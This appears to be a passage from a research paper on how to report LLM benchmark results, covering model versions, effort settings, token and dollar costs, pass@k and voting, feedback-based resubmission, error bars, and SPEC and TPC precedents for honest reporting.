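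The position paper sorts systems into four levels of inference complexity. Its pilot audit of 26 entries across 11 benchmarks found that undisclosed system components were pervasive. With two or three entries per benchmark, the audit can show that the problem exists in many places, but not how common it is. *Stop Reporting* proposes a reporting protocol that normalises scores for compute. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* instead divides systems into the model, the scaffold and the "world" (the workspace and outside information available to the agent). This division suits the results above better than the four levels do, because it includes what tools bring in from outside.

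### What identifies a system

Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, say they began auditing evaluation reports after finding two scores, about ten points apart, for nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark. After an afternoon with both reports and the benchmark's code, they still did not know which score to cite. One tester had used the official agent loop and the other a custom one, and the version label on the official loop had changed in the meantime.

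A report needs to give the model's dated version and the date of the run, because providers can point a general name such as "gpt-4o" at a newer model without telling anyone. Two papers written six months apart may therefore have tested different models under the same name. *GTBench* (2026), a test of graph theory, handles this well. It lists the exact model names used in requests to each provider, and states that no reasoning effort was set for GPT-5, which therefore ran at the default, medium.

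A report has to state the effort setting even when the tester left it out of the request. In *The Price of Thinking*, Moon (2026) ran Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 competition mathematics problems, five times each with effort set to high and five times each with no setting. Setting effort to high cost about one cent more per call (interval 0.2 to 2 cents) and about 13% more per correct answer than leaving it out. Moon also found that the meaning of an omitted setting varies between models, even within one provider. The report should list any cap on reasoning tokens next to the effort setting, because the cap can cut off reasoning that the setting would have allowed.

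A scaffold's name is not enough to identify it, because developers keep changing the code. Moghadasi and Ghaderi ask for a version or commit, which identifies one exact state of the code. They also ask for a digest of the environment in which the agent works, which is a string computed from the contents of the environment's files. Any change to the files produces a different digest, even if a label such as "latest" stays the same. None of the eight agent benchmark papers in their audit gave a digest.

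A disclosure needs to list each tool the system could use. *Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* reports that Google ran Gemini 3 on SWE-bench Verified with a command-line tool, a file tool and a tool for submitting the answer, and averaged ten trials. Other companies made different choices. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 compares several companies' scores on this benchmark, but the paper says that only the scores for Anthropic's own Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 were comparable with each other.

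Context handling covers when the scaffold shortens or summarises the history and whether it keeps the model's earlier reasoning. GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 set-ups differed in whether they kept this reasoning, among other things. Stopping rules cover the limits on steps, tokens and time, and any rule that ends a run early, such as the one McFadyen and colleagues used for repeated answers.

Moghadasi and Ghaderi gave each paper 0, 0.5 or 1 in five areas: the benchmark's identity, the scaffold and environment, the inference settings, the cost and the breakdown of failures. The eight agent papers averaged 0.38, and four papers on older question-and-answer or coding tests averaged 0.66. One person did all the scoring in a single pass, and some of the scores are debatable. For example, the original SWE-bench paper tested models without a scaffold and got 0 for that area, which another auditor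 might have marked as not applicable. The finding on cost depends less on such judgments, since none of the eight agent papers disclosed inference cost in any form.

### Effort labels and hidden reasoning

Effort labels have no common scale, and token use at the same label can differ greatly between providers. *Tampered ML* (2026), which has models judge machine-learning research, found that Gemini and GPT models at "low" effort wrote roughly ten times as many tokens as Claude Opus 4.7 at "low".

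One reason is that developers build the setting in different ways. According to Sun and colleagues, OpenAI trained its open gpt-oss models to follow an effort keyword in their instructions, while Alibaba's Qwen3 has its reasoning interrupted when it reaches a budget. During Kimi K3's training, its developer penalised runs that exceeded a token budget for the problem. The developer of Inkling, another open model, trained it with a numerical effort value and a penalty for each token. None of these methods would make "high" mean the same thing across models.

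Researchers also disagree about what the setting controls. Hu and Wang (2026), in *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, tested two gpt-oss models on six kinds of reasoning task. On arithmetic, the average reasoning length was almost the same at low and high effort. They conclude that the setting limits how much a model can reason, while training largely determines how much it does. Sun and colleagues studied tasks that newer models solved at every setting and found that costs kept rising with effort, so the setting acted more like a fixed multiplier than a limit.

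Both findings may be right for their own models and tasks. Hu and Wang's smaller model is gpt-oss-20b, whose reasoning grew more than eightfold with effort on the factual questions of Zhao and colleagues. A limit on reasoning would explain the difference if the model finishes easy sums long before reaching it but keeps reasoning when it can't recall a fact. But because the same effort label can have no effect on a model's reasoning length in one test and increase it eightfold in another, the label can't replace a token count, even when comparing one model's results on two benchmarks.

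A model can use a lot of inference compute even with reasoning turned off. *Disable “Thinking,” Still Get Thousands of Tokens* (Marie, 2026) examines "instruct" models, which developers offer as direct answerers without long intermediate reasoning. On competition mathematics, Qwen3 4B Instruct 2507 scored nearly 30 points higher than the first Qwen3 release with thinking switched off, by writing thousands of tokens of questions to itself and partial attempts before the answer. Marie found similar behaviour in several other instruct models, though the amount varied widely. Listing such a model under "no reasoning" describes its setting accurately but misleads readers about how much compute it used.

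With these models, testers can at least see and count the extra text. When a provider hides the reasoning, testers should copy the reasoning count from each answer's usage record and report it separately from the visible output. Sun and colleagues want providers to make reasoning charges verifiable and to specify what each effort level controls.

### Counting the tokens in a run

"The run used 20,000 tokens" and "the run used 1.66 million tokens" can describe the same run. Suppose an agent works for 40 turns. Its context grows by 2,000 tokens per turn, from tool results and its own earlier text, and it writes 500 tokens each turn, hidden reasoning included. Its output is 40 × 500, or 20,000 tokens. But the model receives the whole context again at every turn, so its input is

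2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 2,000 × 820 = 1,640,000 tokens.

Input and output together come to 1.66 million, 83 times the output alone, although the context never exceeds 80,000 tokens by much.

Each turn adds 2,000 new input tokens, or 80,000 over the run, and the other 1.56 million are repeats. With caching, providers can store the results of processing the start of a prompt and reuse them when the next request begins with the same text. They usually charge much less for cached input. The table assumes prices per million tokens of $2 for input, $0.20 for cached input and $10 for output.

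| Type of token | Tokens | Cost without caching | Cost with caching |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input | 80,000 | $0.16 | $0.16 |
| Repeated input | 1,560,000 | $3.12 | $0.31 |
| Output | 20,000 | $0.20 | $0.20 |
| Total | 1,660,000 | $3.48 | $0.67 |

The model does the same work in both cases, but one bill is five times the other. A dollar figure is therefore hard to interpret unless the report also gives the share of input that came from the cache. The example assumes perfect caching and no storage fee. In practice, a provider may delete the stored results during a long pause, such as when the agent waits for a program to finish, and then charge the full price again.

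Even with caching, input makes up 70% of the cost in this example. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) found that input tokens also dominated the cost of real programming tasks with caching enabled. GPT-5.6 Luna cost more with reasoning switched off than at low effort because it made many more calls, which raised its average input charge from $0.0021 to $0.0258 per task.

Input grows roughly with the square of the number of turns. At 80 turns, the example agent would write twice as much but read almost four times as much, and the run would cost $13.36 without caching and $1.98 with it. How much an agent can write within a token budget therefore depends on whether the budget includes input. Under McFadyen and colleagues' count, which does, a limit of 10 million tokens would let this agent work for 99 turns and write fewer than 50,000 tokens, if nothing shortened its context. Capping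 only output at 10 million tokens would allow about 200 times as much writing.

Models other than the tested system may use tokens during a test. In OpenAI's run of Tau2-bench Telecom, a customer-service benchmark, GPT-4.1 played the customer. *GTBench* used GPT-4o to grade the answers. These models add to the compute used in testing without helping the tested system, so their tokens should be listed separately. If a second model summarises the agent's history, plans its work or chooses among its answers, its tokens belong in the system's own total, because its work affects what the system submits. A grader that tells the agent whether an attempt succeeded and lets it try again both grades and helps the system, so the report should state that the agent received this feedback and list the grader's tokens on a separate line.

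### Tokens, dollars, time and raw computation

Tokens are the most practical unit for recording compute, because providers report them and token counts don't change when prices do. They are less useful for comparing models, because developers divide text into tokens differently and a large model uses more compute per token than a small one. For this reason, *SLR* (2025), a logic benchmark, warns readers not to treat its token counts as direct comparisons of efficiency.

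Measuring raw computation avoids this difficulty in principle. A common approximation is two arithmetic operations per token for each parameter the model uses, where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. A model that uses 20 billion parameters per token needs about 4 × 10^16 operations to process a million tokens, and one that uses 200 billion needs ten times as many. The approximation leaves out the extra work of relating each token to a long context. Cached tokens also need separate treatment because the provider skips most of the work of reprocessing them. Testers can make this estimate for open models, but developers of closed models usually do not publish parameter counts. Even with a correct figure, a buyer would not know what the run costs or how long it takes.

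A dollar figure accounts for differences in model size and token type in one number that most readers understand. *Benchmarking Costs Climb* reports token counts and costs for two older OpenAI models that Artificial Analysis ran on seven benchmarks. The reasoning model o1 produced 44 million tokens, 8 times as many as GPT-4o, but cost $2,767 to test, 25 times as much. The token counts alone greatly understate the difference in cost.

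Prices also reflect things other than computing. OpenAI announced GPT-5.5 at $5 per million input tokens and $30 per million output tokens, with a half-price rate for work that can wait and 2.5 times the standard rate for priority service. The same tokens can therefore cost five times as much on one service as on another. GPT-5.5 Pro costs six times as much per token as GPT-5.5, though the underlying model is the same.

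Prices also change quickly. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) calculates that after the release of DeepSeek R1, the per-token price of reasoning models fell within two quarters from 83 times that of other models to about half. The paper predicts that future prices will bundle visible text, hidden reasoning and adjustable compute, which would make them harder to compare. Sun and colleagues separate token counts from dollar estimates so that anyone can recalculate the cost at new prices. A report can do the same by giving token counts by type and the date and source of the price list.

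Clock time matters to a person waiting for an answer, but it depends on the provider's hardware and how busy that hardware is. In Codex, OpenAI offers a fast mode for GPT-5.5 that generates tokens 1.5 times as quickly at 2.5 times the cost. In a test with a one-hour limit, the model could generate up to 50% more tokens in that mode. Clock time also doesn't measure parallel work, since ten attempts made at once can take about as long as one.

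Sun and colleagues put a price on waiting:

full cost = provider's bill + w × N / (3600 × r)

N is the number of tokens generated, r is the speed in tokens per second, and w is an hourly wage, for which they use the US average of $33.54. If the agent in the worked example generated 50 tokens per second, its 20,000 output tokens would take 400 seconds and add $3.73, more than five times its bill of $0.67 with caching. The formula assumes that the user does nothing else while waiting, which is plausible for a short chat but much less plausible for an agent working overnight.

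The choice of unit can change a conclusion. Sun and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 Terra, another model in Sol's family, comparing constant xhigh effort with starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only after a failed check. The second policy cost 4.8% less by the provider's bill and 19.5% less with waiting included. For comparisons between agents and people, METR notes that both sides' spending has to be expressed in a common unit, such as dollars. Most other reports should use tokens by type as the basic record and dollars as the summary, and add time where someone has to wait for the result.

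### Caps, averages and expensive runs

Reports often give only the cap on a system's compute or only the amount it used to produce its score. McFadyen and colleagues' HealthBench runs without feedback all stopped early, so quoting the cap would overstate the compute behind their score. When a report gives only the average use, readers also need the share of runs that hit the cap to tell whether the runs ended on their own or were cut off.

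An average can also misrepresent the typical run. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* describes token use in programming tasks as heavy-tailed, meaning a few runs use far more than the rest. If nine runs use 200,000 tokens each and the tenth uses 8.2 million, the mean is 1 million and the median is 200,000. Someone budgeting for a thousand such runs needs the mean, but the median is a better guess at what the next run will use. A report should give both, along with a high percentile or the maximum.

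The average also depends on which runs it includes. Sun and colleagues cite earlier work on software agents in which failed attempts used more compute than successful ones, so an average over successes alone understates compute use. If the score comes from the best of several attempts, the total has to cover all of them. Runs that the tester discarded and repeated because of a technical fault reveal little about the system's efficiency, but anyone reproducing the test may encounter similar faults, so the report should list the number of these runs and their compute use separately.

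### Putting the cost next to the score

Database vendors have had to report cost with performance for decades. TPC-C, a benchmark that simulates a wholesale supplier's orders, measures orders processed per minute, a rate called tpmC. The standard (TPC, 2010) requires every reference to a result to include the tpmC, the price per tpmC and the date the priced system becomes available. For example, a system that costs $500,000 and processes a million orders per minute has a price of $0.50 per tpmC. A vendor can raise tpmC by adding hardware, but the price per tpmC then includes the cost of that hardware.

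The rule applies to every reference to a result, including advertisements, where a vendor would be most tempted to quote speed alone. TPC also sets response-time limits, so a system can't raise its rate by making customers wait too long. It bans special pricing that improves the benchmark result without a corresponding benefit to real customers. An optional energy standard adds watts per tpmC, which is closer than price to a measure of physical resources. Results are comparable only if they follow the same revision of the standard.

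AI evaluators can copy the requirement to quote cost with every score, but combining the two into a single ratio would work badly. A company that needs twice the throughput can often buy roughly twice the equipment, so price per unit of throughput is a useful measure. Accuracy does not add up this way, since two systems that solve the same 40% of tasks still solve only 40% together. Suppose one model scores 20% at $0.10 per task and another scores 80% at $1. The weaker model costs 0.5 cents per percentage point and the stronger one 1.25 cents, so the ratio favours the weaker model even though it solves far fewer tasks.

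ARC Prize's leaderboard plots score against cost per task, so readers can see which systems reach a given score and what each costs, and can rule out any system that another beats on both. In tests of GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, the run that scored 99.9% cost less than the one that scored 62.7%, which cost less than the one that scored 17.5%. Few readers would guess that order from the effort labels or the scores alone.

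OpenAI's table for GPT-5.5 lists scores of 95.0% on ARC-AGI-1 and 85.0% on ARC-AGI-2, two earlier puzzle benchmarks from ARC Prize, with no cost next to either. According to a note below the tables, OpenAI ran its models at xhigh effort in a research environment, where output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's. TPC's rule would require a price alongside each score, and the date when customers could first buy the system that achieved it.

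## Reporting sampling, repeated attempts and answer selection

A token total reported with a score does not show how the system used the tokens. A model might have used a million tokens on one long attempt, or it might have made ten short attempts and the tester counted only the best. Of the 61 sources McFadyen and colleagues collected, 56% did not state how many independent attempts the model made at each task, and 46% did not state how many answers it could submit per attempt. On some benchmarks, these choices change the score by 20 points or more.

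### Temperature, seeds and run-to-run variation

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a raw score, and software turns the scores into probabilities and draws a token at random. The *temperature* T controls how strongly the draw favours likely tokens. If ℓ_i is the raw score of token i, its probability is

p_i = exp(ℓ_i / T) / (exp(ℓ_1 / T) + exp(ℓ_2 / T) + …)

Suppose only two tokens are plausible, with probabilities of 75% and 25% at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 0.5, the probabilities become 90% and 10%, and at 2 they become about 63% and 37%. At 0, the software always picks the most likely token, which researchers call greedy decoding.

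Temperature can affect accuracy as well as variety. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared greedy decoding with single answers sampled at temperature 0.7, using three small open models on two mathematics benchmarks. Greedy decoding scored 5.7 points higher (interval 0.5 to 11.0) in one of the six comparisons. The other five showed no clear difference, so that result may be due to chance.

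Many testers also cut off unlikely tokens. Top-k keeps the k most likely tokens, and top-p keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to at least p. Hariri, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* that the order of these cut-offs matters. For example, suppose four tokens have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 10% and 10%, with a top-k of 2 and a top-p of 0.6. Applying top-p first leaves two tokens, and top-k then removes neither. Applying top-k first also leaves two, but their probabilities rescale to 62.5% and 37.5%, so top-p then keeps only the first. A report should therefore give the temperature, any cut-offs and their order, and note if the provider does not let testers see or set these.

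A *seed* is the number that starts the random draws. Reusing it should give the same answer, but numerical precision and the way requests are grouped can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen, and the rest of the answer may then differ. Even greedy decoding may not give exactly the same answer each time. Publishing a seed helps others rerun a test but does not show how much the score varies between runs.

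### What each kind of score represents

Testers can turn several attempts at a question into a score in different ways, and each way corresponds to a different use of the model.

| Score | What counts as success | Real use it represents |
|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt accuracy | Each attempt counts separately, averaged over n runs | A user asks once and takes the answer |
| pass@k | At least one of k attempts is right | Someone can check every attempt reliably, for example with a complete set of software tests |
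| Majority vote | The most common of n answers is right | A service asks several times and returns the most frequent short answer |
| Best-of-n | The answer that a selector picks from n is right | A service drafts several answers and a model or program chooses one |
| Resubmission with feedback | The model gets it right after hearing that earlier answers were wrong | An agent works with a proof checker or test program |
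| Resubmission without feedback | The model gets it right after reconsidering | A user asks the model to look again |

Single-attempt accuracy is the best default because it doesn't require a checker or a selector. Running the test n times and averaging the scores makes the estimate more precise without giving the model extra chances.

### Calculating pass@k

A tester who wants pass@5 could make exactly five attempts per question and see whether any succeeded. It is more precise to make more attempts and average over every possible group of five. If c of n attempts were right, the estimate for that question is

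pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n. The fraction is the share of groups of k attempts that contain only wrong answers. McFadyen and colleagues use this estimator from a 2021 paper by Chen and colleagues on models that write code.

If a model gets three of ten attempts right, its estimated pass@1 is 3/10, or 0.30. There are 252 possible groups of five attempts, and 21 of them contain only wrong answers, so its estimated pass@5 is 1 − 21/252, or about 0.92. The same ten answers can therefore be reported as 30% or 92%. A common shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.30)^5, gives about 0.83. It underestimates pass@5 on average because it treats the observed 30% as the model's exact success rate.

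Guessing and grading errors also raise pass@k. On a question with four options, blind guessing gives a pass@10 of 94%. A grader that accepts 2% of wrong answers could raise pass@10 by as much as 18 percentage points. McFadyen and colleagues left out the multiple-choice questions in Humanity's Last Exam because a model allowed to keep submitting answers would eventually guess the right one. They also checked the grading model against two stronger ones and found one wrongly accepted answer among 2,186, an error rate too low to explain their gains from repeated attempts.

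Hariri and colleagues propose reporting a profile instead of one value. For k attempts, the profile gives the share of questions with at least one right answer, at least two, and so on up to k. Suppose one model always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest, while another has a 50% chance of solving any question on each attempt. Both have a single-attempt accuracy of 50%. With five attempts, the first model's profile is 50% at every level. The second model gets at least one right answer on 97% of questions, but five right answers on only 3%. Someone who can check the answers would prefer the second model, while someone running an unattended process might prefer the first, if they can tell which questions it can solve.

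In the study's tests on 3,600 graduate-level questions, gpt-oss-20b at high effort was right in 45.0% of attempts. At least one of 80 attempts was right on 81.9% of questions, and all 80 were right on 9.5%. A report with limited space can give single-attempt accuracy, pass@k and the all-correct rate, which show most of this spread. A system that returns one answer still needs its own score, because these figures describe only the attempts.

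### Majority votes and the Grok 3 chart

A majority vote can fail on the ten answers from the example above. Suppose the right answer is 204. Three attempts give 204, four give 210, and the other three each give a different number. The vote returns 210, although pass@5 is 0.92. If the seven wrong answers had all been different, 204 would have won with three votes. The result depends on how many of the wrong answers agree, which pass@k does not measure.

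Strictly speaking, most of these votes are plurality votes, since the winning answer doesn't need more than half of the votes. The report should state how the evaluation breaks ties, handles unreadable answers, and determines whether two answers, such as 0.5 and 1/2, are the same.

A dispute in February 2025 shows what goes wrong when a chart mixes votes with single attempts. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) announced the company's new Grok 3 models. As a blog post on Kowatek recounts, xAI's chart for the AIME 2025 mathematics competition showed two Grok 3 models ahead of o3-mini-high, then OpenAI's best available model. OpenAI employees objected that the chart left out their model's "cons@64" score, the result of a vote among 64 attempts. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* (2025) gives the figures:

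| Model | Single attempt | Vote among 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini (high) | 86.6% (from the MathArena leaderboard) | Not on the chart |

Both Grok models scored below the other model on single attempts. They led only when the chart compared their result from a vote among 64 attempts with the other model's single-attempt score. According to Tech Edition (2025), xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin replied that OpenAI had published similarly misleading charts, although those compared OpenAI's own models.

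The objection was right about the chart, but it does not show that Grok 3 was the weaker model overall. AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so Grok 3 mini's 4.6-point deficit is between one and two questions. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, a news analysis from the time, reports that Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini at high effort on three other benchmarks, and that xAI did not specify how much extra compute it had used to get its higher scores. A labelled chart of all six scores would have settled most of the dispute.

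### Choosing one answer from several

Providers sell systems that combine several attempts or agents. Scientific American reported in 2025 that xAI charged $30 a month for Grok 4 and $300 for a package with multiple agents and research tools. A score for such a product should be based on the answer the product itself selects, because producing a right answer is often easier than recognising which answer is right.

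Hariri and colleagues measured this gap on 120 competition problems, with 80 attempts at each. Their strongest model on single attempts, a version of Qwen3, got 75.6% of attempts right. At least one of its 80 attempts was right on 91.7% of the problems, but a vote among all 80 scored 78.3%. Picking the answer whose tokens had the highest average log-probability scored 65.8%, almost ten percentage points below a single attempt. Adding candidates made this method less accurate, because there were more chances for a wrong answer to have a high average log-probability.

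A selector with access to the reference answers reached 89.2%. Hariri and colleagues present this as a diagnostic, since no user would have the answers. A report on best-of-n therefore has to identify the selector and the information it received. Testers should also set any thresholds on separate questions, or the selector will be partly tuned to the test questions.

In a common kind of best-of-n, the model chooses among its own answers. Mirzaei drew eight answers per question and compared the model's choice with the most common answer among the eight. For a 3-billion-parameter model on competition mathematics, the model's choice was right 52.0% of the time and the most common answer 69.3%. For a 7-billion-parameter model, the most common answer led by only one or two percentage points, which could be chance. Much larger models may choose better, but Mirzaei did not test any.

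### Telling the model whether it was right

McFadyen and colleagues measured how much resubmission added to the first answer's score, with and without feedback on correctness. In a separate analysis, they compared one long trajectory given a benchmark's full token budget with ten trajectories given a tenth of that budget each. All gains are in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Resubmission with feedback | Resubmission without feedback | Ten attempts instead of one |
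|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.2 | 9.3 | 18.9 |
| HealthBench | 15.7 | 12.7 | 28.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16.0 | 12.7 | 2.8 |
| TerminalBench | 12.4 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| FrontierMath | 7.5 | 5.3 | 2.8 |

On Humanity's Last Exam, resubmission with feedback roughly doubled the share of questions solved. The message "incorrect" comes from the answer key, so it gives the model information that an ordinary user could not. The model can rule out its first answer and try another, and the run stops at the first correct answer, before the model can replace it with a wrong one. On a four-option question, a model told whether each guess is right can find the answer in at most four guesses without knowing the subject.

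A reader who does not know about the feedback may therefore think the model can find and recognise the answer on its own. A score obtained with feedback represents performance on work where a reliable check exists, such as a programmer's tests or a proof checker. McFadyen and colleagues consider such feedback less realistic for open-ended expert questions. Even for software, the tests that grade a benchmark may be more complete than those a programmer would have.

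The figures without feedback also depend on the answer key, though less directly, because the model got credit if any of its submissions was correct. A report should state which submission counts, whether the model received feedback, what the feedback contained and how many submissions the model could make. The limit on submissions matters because, with feedback, reaching 90% of the total gain took 13 submissions on Humanity's Last Exam and three on FrontierMath.

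Only Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro showed a statistically significant overall benefit from feedback. On the other three benchmarks, the gains were larger with feedback, but the differences may be noise.

### One long attempt or ten short ones

The gains in the table's last column come from dividing the same budget into shorter trajectories. Larger budgets add further gains. On Humanity's Last Exam, ten shorter trajectories raised the share of questions solved from 41.7% to 60.6%. On FrontierMath, the share rose from 62.5% to 65.3%, but the set has only twelve problems, so the increase equals a third of one problem and is compatible with no gain.

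An exam question needs little set-up, so a new attempt can try a different idea at once. An agent repairing software first has to read files and run tests, and ten short attempts repeat that work ten times. This explanation fits the total budgets at which splitting tokens across attempts began to help, which were about 219,000 tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and somewhere between 23 and 30 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

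Splitting the budget across several attempts also helped newer models less. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. A comparison between generations can therefore favour the older model if both have to split their budget. These scores all count a task as solved if any attempt succeeded, so they overstate how well a system would do if it had to choose one answer.

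### Repeated sampling against self-criticism

Developers often show that a new prompting method beats a single attempt. Self-Refine, for example, has the model criticise and rewrite its answer. With three rounds it makes seven calls to the model, so an improvement could come from the extra tokens alone. Mirzaei tested such methods against a majority vote that used the same number of generated tokens.

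One study generated 16 independent answers to each of 150 questions per benchmark and calculated the accuracy of a vote among 1 to 16 of them. It plotted this accuracy against tokens used, then compared each method with voting at the same token count. On competition mathematics, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 66.7% with Self-Refine, using 2,627 tokens per question, while a vote using the same number of tokens scored 73.0%. A single greedy answer also scored 66.7%, using 543 tokens.

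No method was reliably better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons. Voting was reliably better in ten, all against methods that had the model inspect its own work. Only two of those ten results remained significant after correcting for the number of comparisons, so the evidence that these methods are worse than voting is weaker than the evidence that no method is better. The tests covered only mathematics and models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, with one prompt per method. Voting needs short answers that a program can compare, so the result does not carry over to essays or summaries, where criticism may be more useful.

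The result also concerns criticism without outside information. In *Interaction Scaling*, revising code after feedback beat independent attempts at the larger token budgets, probably because the feedback contained information the model did not already have.

Reflexion, one of Mirzaei's methods, has a model judge its answer and retry if it judges it wrong. The smallest model judged itself right on every question, so it never retried, and its Reflexion result came from a single attempt per question. If a method lets a model decide when to do extra work, reports should therefore state how often the model did it.

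### Error bars over questions and over runs

A score can change because the model answers the same questions differently next time, or because the test happened to contain easier or harder questions. These are separate sources of error. For a test of Q questions with n runs of each, the standard error for results on new questions of the same kind is

SE = √((B + W/n) / Q)

B is the variance of the model's success rate from question to question. W is the variance between attempts at the same question, averaged over the questions. For reruns of the same questions, B does not contribute to the standard error, which is √(W / (nQ)).

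Suppose a model has a 90% chance of answering each of 50 questions correctly and a 10% chance for each of another 50. Then B is 0.16 and W is 0.09.

| Runs | Standard error, same questions | Standard error, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 points | 5.0 points |
| 5 | 1.3 points | 4.2 points |

Averaging five runs more than halves the error from rerunning the same questions, but it only slightly reduces the error that also reflects the choice of questions, because more runs do not add questions. A report should give the number of runs and both errors, or at least say which error it gives. For example, Mirzaei's intervals account for the choice of questions but not for reruns, and he warns that they may overstate significance for methods that use random draws.

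When two models answer the same questions, the tester should calculate the difference question by question, which removes much of the variation due to question difficulty. Even then, Mirzaei estimates that a tester with 150 questions can typically detect only differences of about five to six points or more. For a vote or a best-of-n score, a rerun has to repeat the whole procedure, from generating new attempts to selecting the answer.

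### Timeouts, refusals and truncated answers

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right and 25 wrong, runs out of tokens on 10 and refuses 5. Its score is 60% if the tester counts unfinished answers and refusals as wrong, and 71% if the tester excludes them. Both conventions exist, so the report has to state which one was used and how many answers were right, wrong, unfinished and refused.

The rule for scoring unreadable answers can reverse a comparison. Mirzaei capped each answer at 1,024 tokens and scored unreadable answers as wrong. On competition mathematics with the 7-billion-parameter model, best-of-n scored 2.4 points lower than voting. When he kept only the 109 of 150 questions that every method answered readably, best-of-n scored 2.7 points higher. Neither analysis is clearly right, because the excluded questions were mostly the longer and harder ones.

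Truncation also affects effort levels unequally. In one of Hariri and colleagues' tests, gpt-oss-20b reached the 81,920-token cap in 16% of its answers at high effort and in none at low effort. Leaving out truncated answers would inflate the score at high effort.

In the main score, it is best to count an answer as wrong if the model ran out of its stated budget, since the budget is part of the test. If the tester's own equipment fails, a rerun is reasonable if the tester applies the same rule to every model. McFadyen and colleagues, for instance, reran every trajectory in which a single model call exceeded 90 minutes. Refusals should be reported separately, because a model that declines a question may still be able to answer it correctly.

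### Replaying a result and reproducing it

Hariri and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reproducibility. The first, *exact replay*, means reconstructing the same answers, selections and scores. It requires the raw answers, the information the selector used, its decisions and an identifier for each answer's random draws. Generating the answers again would also require the same software version, numerical formats, hardware and grouping of requests.

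*Distributional reproducibility* means that an independent rerun gives a statistically compatible score. The report has to state in advance what "compatible" means and which kinds of variation that definition covers. If two runs each have a standard error of 3 points, the standard error of their difference is about 4.2 points, so scores 8 points apart could still be compatible.

Outsiders usually can't reproduce a closed model's exact outputs because they don't control the provider's hardware or how requests are grouped. They can still rerun the scoring if the tester keeps the answers. For generation, the realistic standard is distributional reproducibility, meaning that repeated runs produce a similar distribution of results. SPEC similarly expects later testers to reproduce a reported speed within a small range.

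### SPEC's rule on repeated runs

SPEC does not let testers choose their best run. Under the CPU 2026 rules, a tester runs each benchmark either three times and reports the median time, or twice and reports the slower time. SPEC introduced the median with its 1995 suites. Before then, testers could pick the best timings from several runs. SPEC's *What's New for the CPU95 Benchmarks* explains that the change would end the quoting of "that one-in-a-hundred case where everything lines up just right".

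AI testers may also be tempted to report only their best run. With a standard error of 3 points between runs, reporting the best of three adds about 2.5 points to the score on average, and reporting the best of ten adds about 4.6. The increase comes from selecting the highest score, not from any improvement in the model, so users would not benefit from it.

The median suits AI tests less well. A pass-or-fail question has only two possible results, so the median of three runs is whichever result occurs at least twice. This would turn a 30% chance of success into 22% and a 70% chance into 78%. Taking the worse of two runs would turn 70% into 49%. The mean of all runs estimates the model's actual success rate without this distortion. Testers should fix the number of runs beforehand and report it with the mean.

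Two other SPEC rules apply more directly to AI evaluations. All runs behind a result page must come from one continuous session, so a tester cannot assemble a result from the best parts of several sessions. AI testers can prevent the same kind of selection by declaring a batch of runs in advance and publishing all of it. SPEC also forbids a system from retaining anything it learned about a particular program from one run to the next. An agent that keeps notes between attempts would break the same principle, and its attempts would not be independent. The tester should clear the notes before each attempt, or report the whole series as one long attempt.

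## Giving a common-settings score beside a tuned score

A tester who averages every run can still pick the best effort setting, scaffold and voting scheme for each benchmark. OpenAI's results table for GPT-6 Astra partly does this, giving the highest score at any reasoning setting. A customer who uses one setting for everything may not get all of those scores. SPEC's members had the same problem with compiler flags in the early 1990s. They solved it by defining two results, a base result with common settings and a peak result tuned for each program, and making the base result compulsory.

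### How base results became compulsory

SPEC's 1992 suites contained 20 programs, and by late 1993 vendors were choosing different compiler flags for each one. One vendor set 18 parameters for a single program. Few customers had the time or the knowledge to do this with their own software.

SPEC adopted parts of Hewlett-Packard's proposal for restrictions, probably in the winter of 1993–94, judging by an undated report in Tech Monitor. Under the plan, vendors would have to show a baseline result with every tuned one. On its archived page about the 1992 suites, SPEC describes the baseline rules as an attempt to stop vendors from applying "all sorts of esoteric compiler technology" to a benchmark meant to be generally applicable.

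SPEC issued the baseline rules in the summer of 1994 but dropped its plan to make vendors show the results, requiring only that they make them available. Around the end of that year, the newsletter editor Andrew Allison asked how many vendors had given baseline results in press releases or product material since 1 July. Tech Monitor reported that his newsletter had not come across any. Vendors did have baseline results, and SPEC (1995) printed a table of them in its own newsletter in March. The finding rests on one newsletter's search, but it is easy to believe because no vendor wanted to advertise its lower number while competitors advertised their higher ones.

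SPEC made the base result compulsory with its next suites, CPU95. SPEC (1995) explains that its members agreed to compile the benchmarks the way users compile programs, but users do this differently. Some try many compilers and flags, and others use the basic options the vendor suggests. SPEC could not match everyone, so it chose two reference points. Case (1995), in *SPEC95 Retires SPEC92*, describes the arrangement as SPEC's best resolution so far of the arguments on both sides.

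According to Case, the base result required another trial, and a full trial took 48 hours on SPEC's reference machine. The base rule also affected which programs SPEC chose. A common set of flags is only meaningful if it covers a good number of programs, so adding C programs to the floating-point suite would have made it much longer. This was one reason SPEC kept that suite entirely in Fortran.

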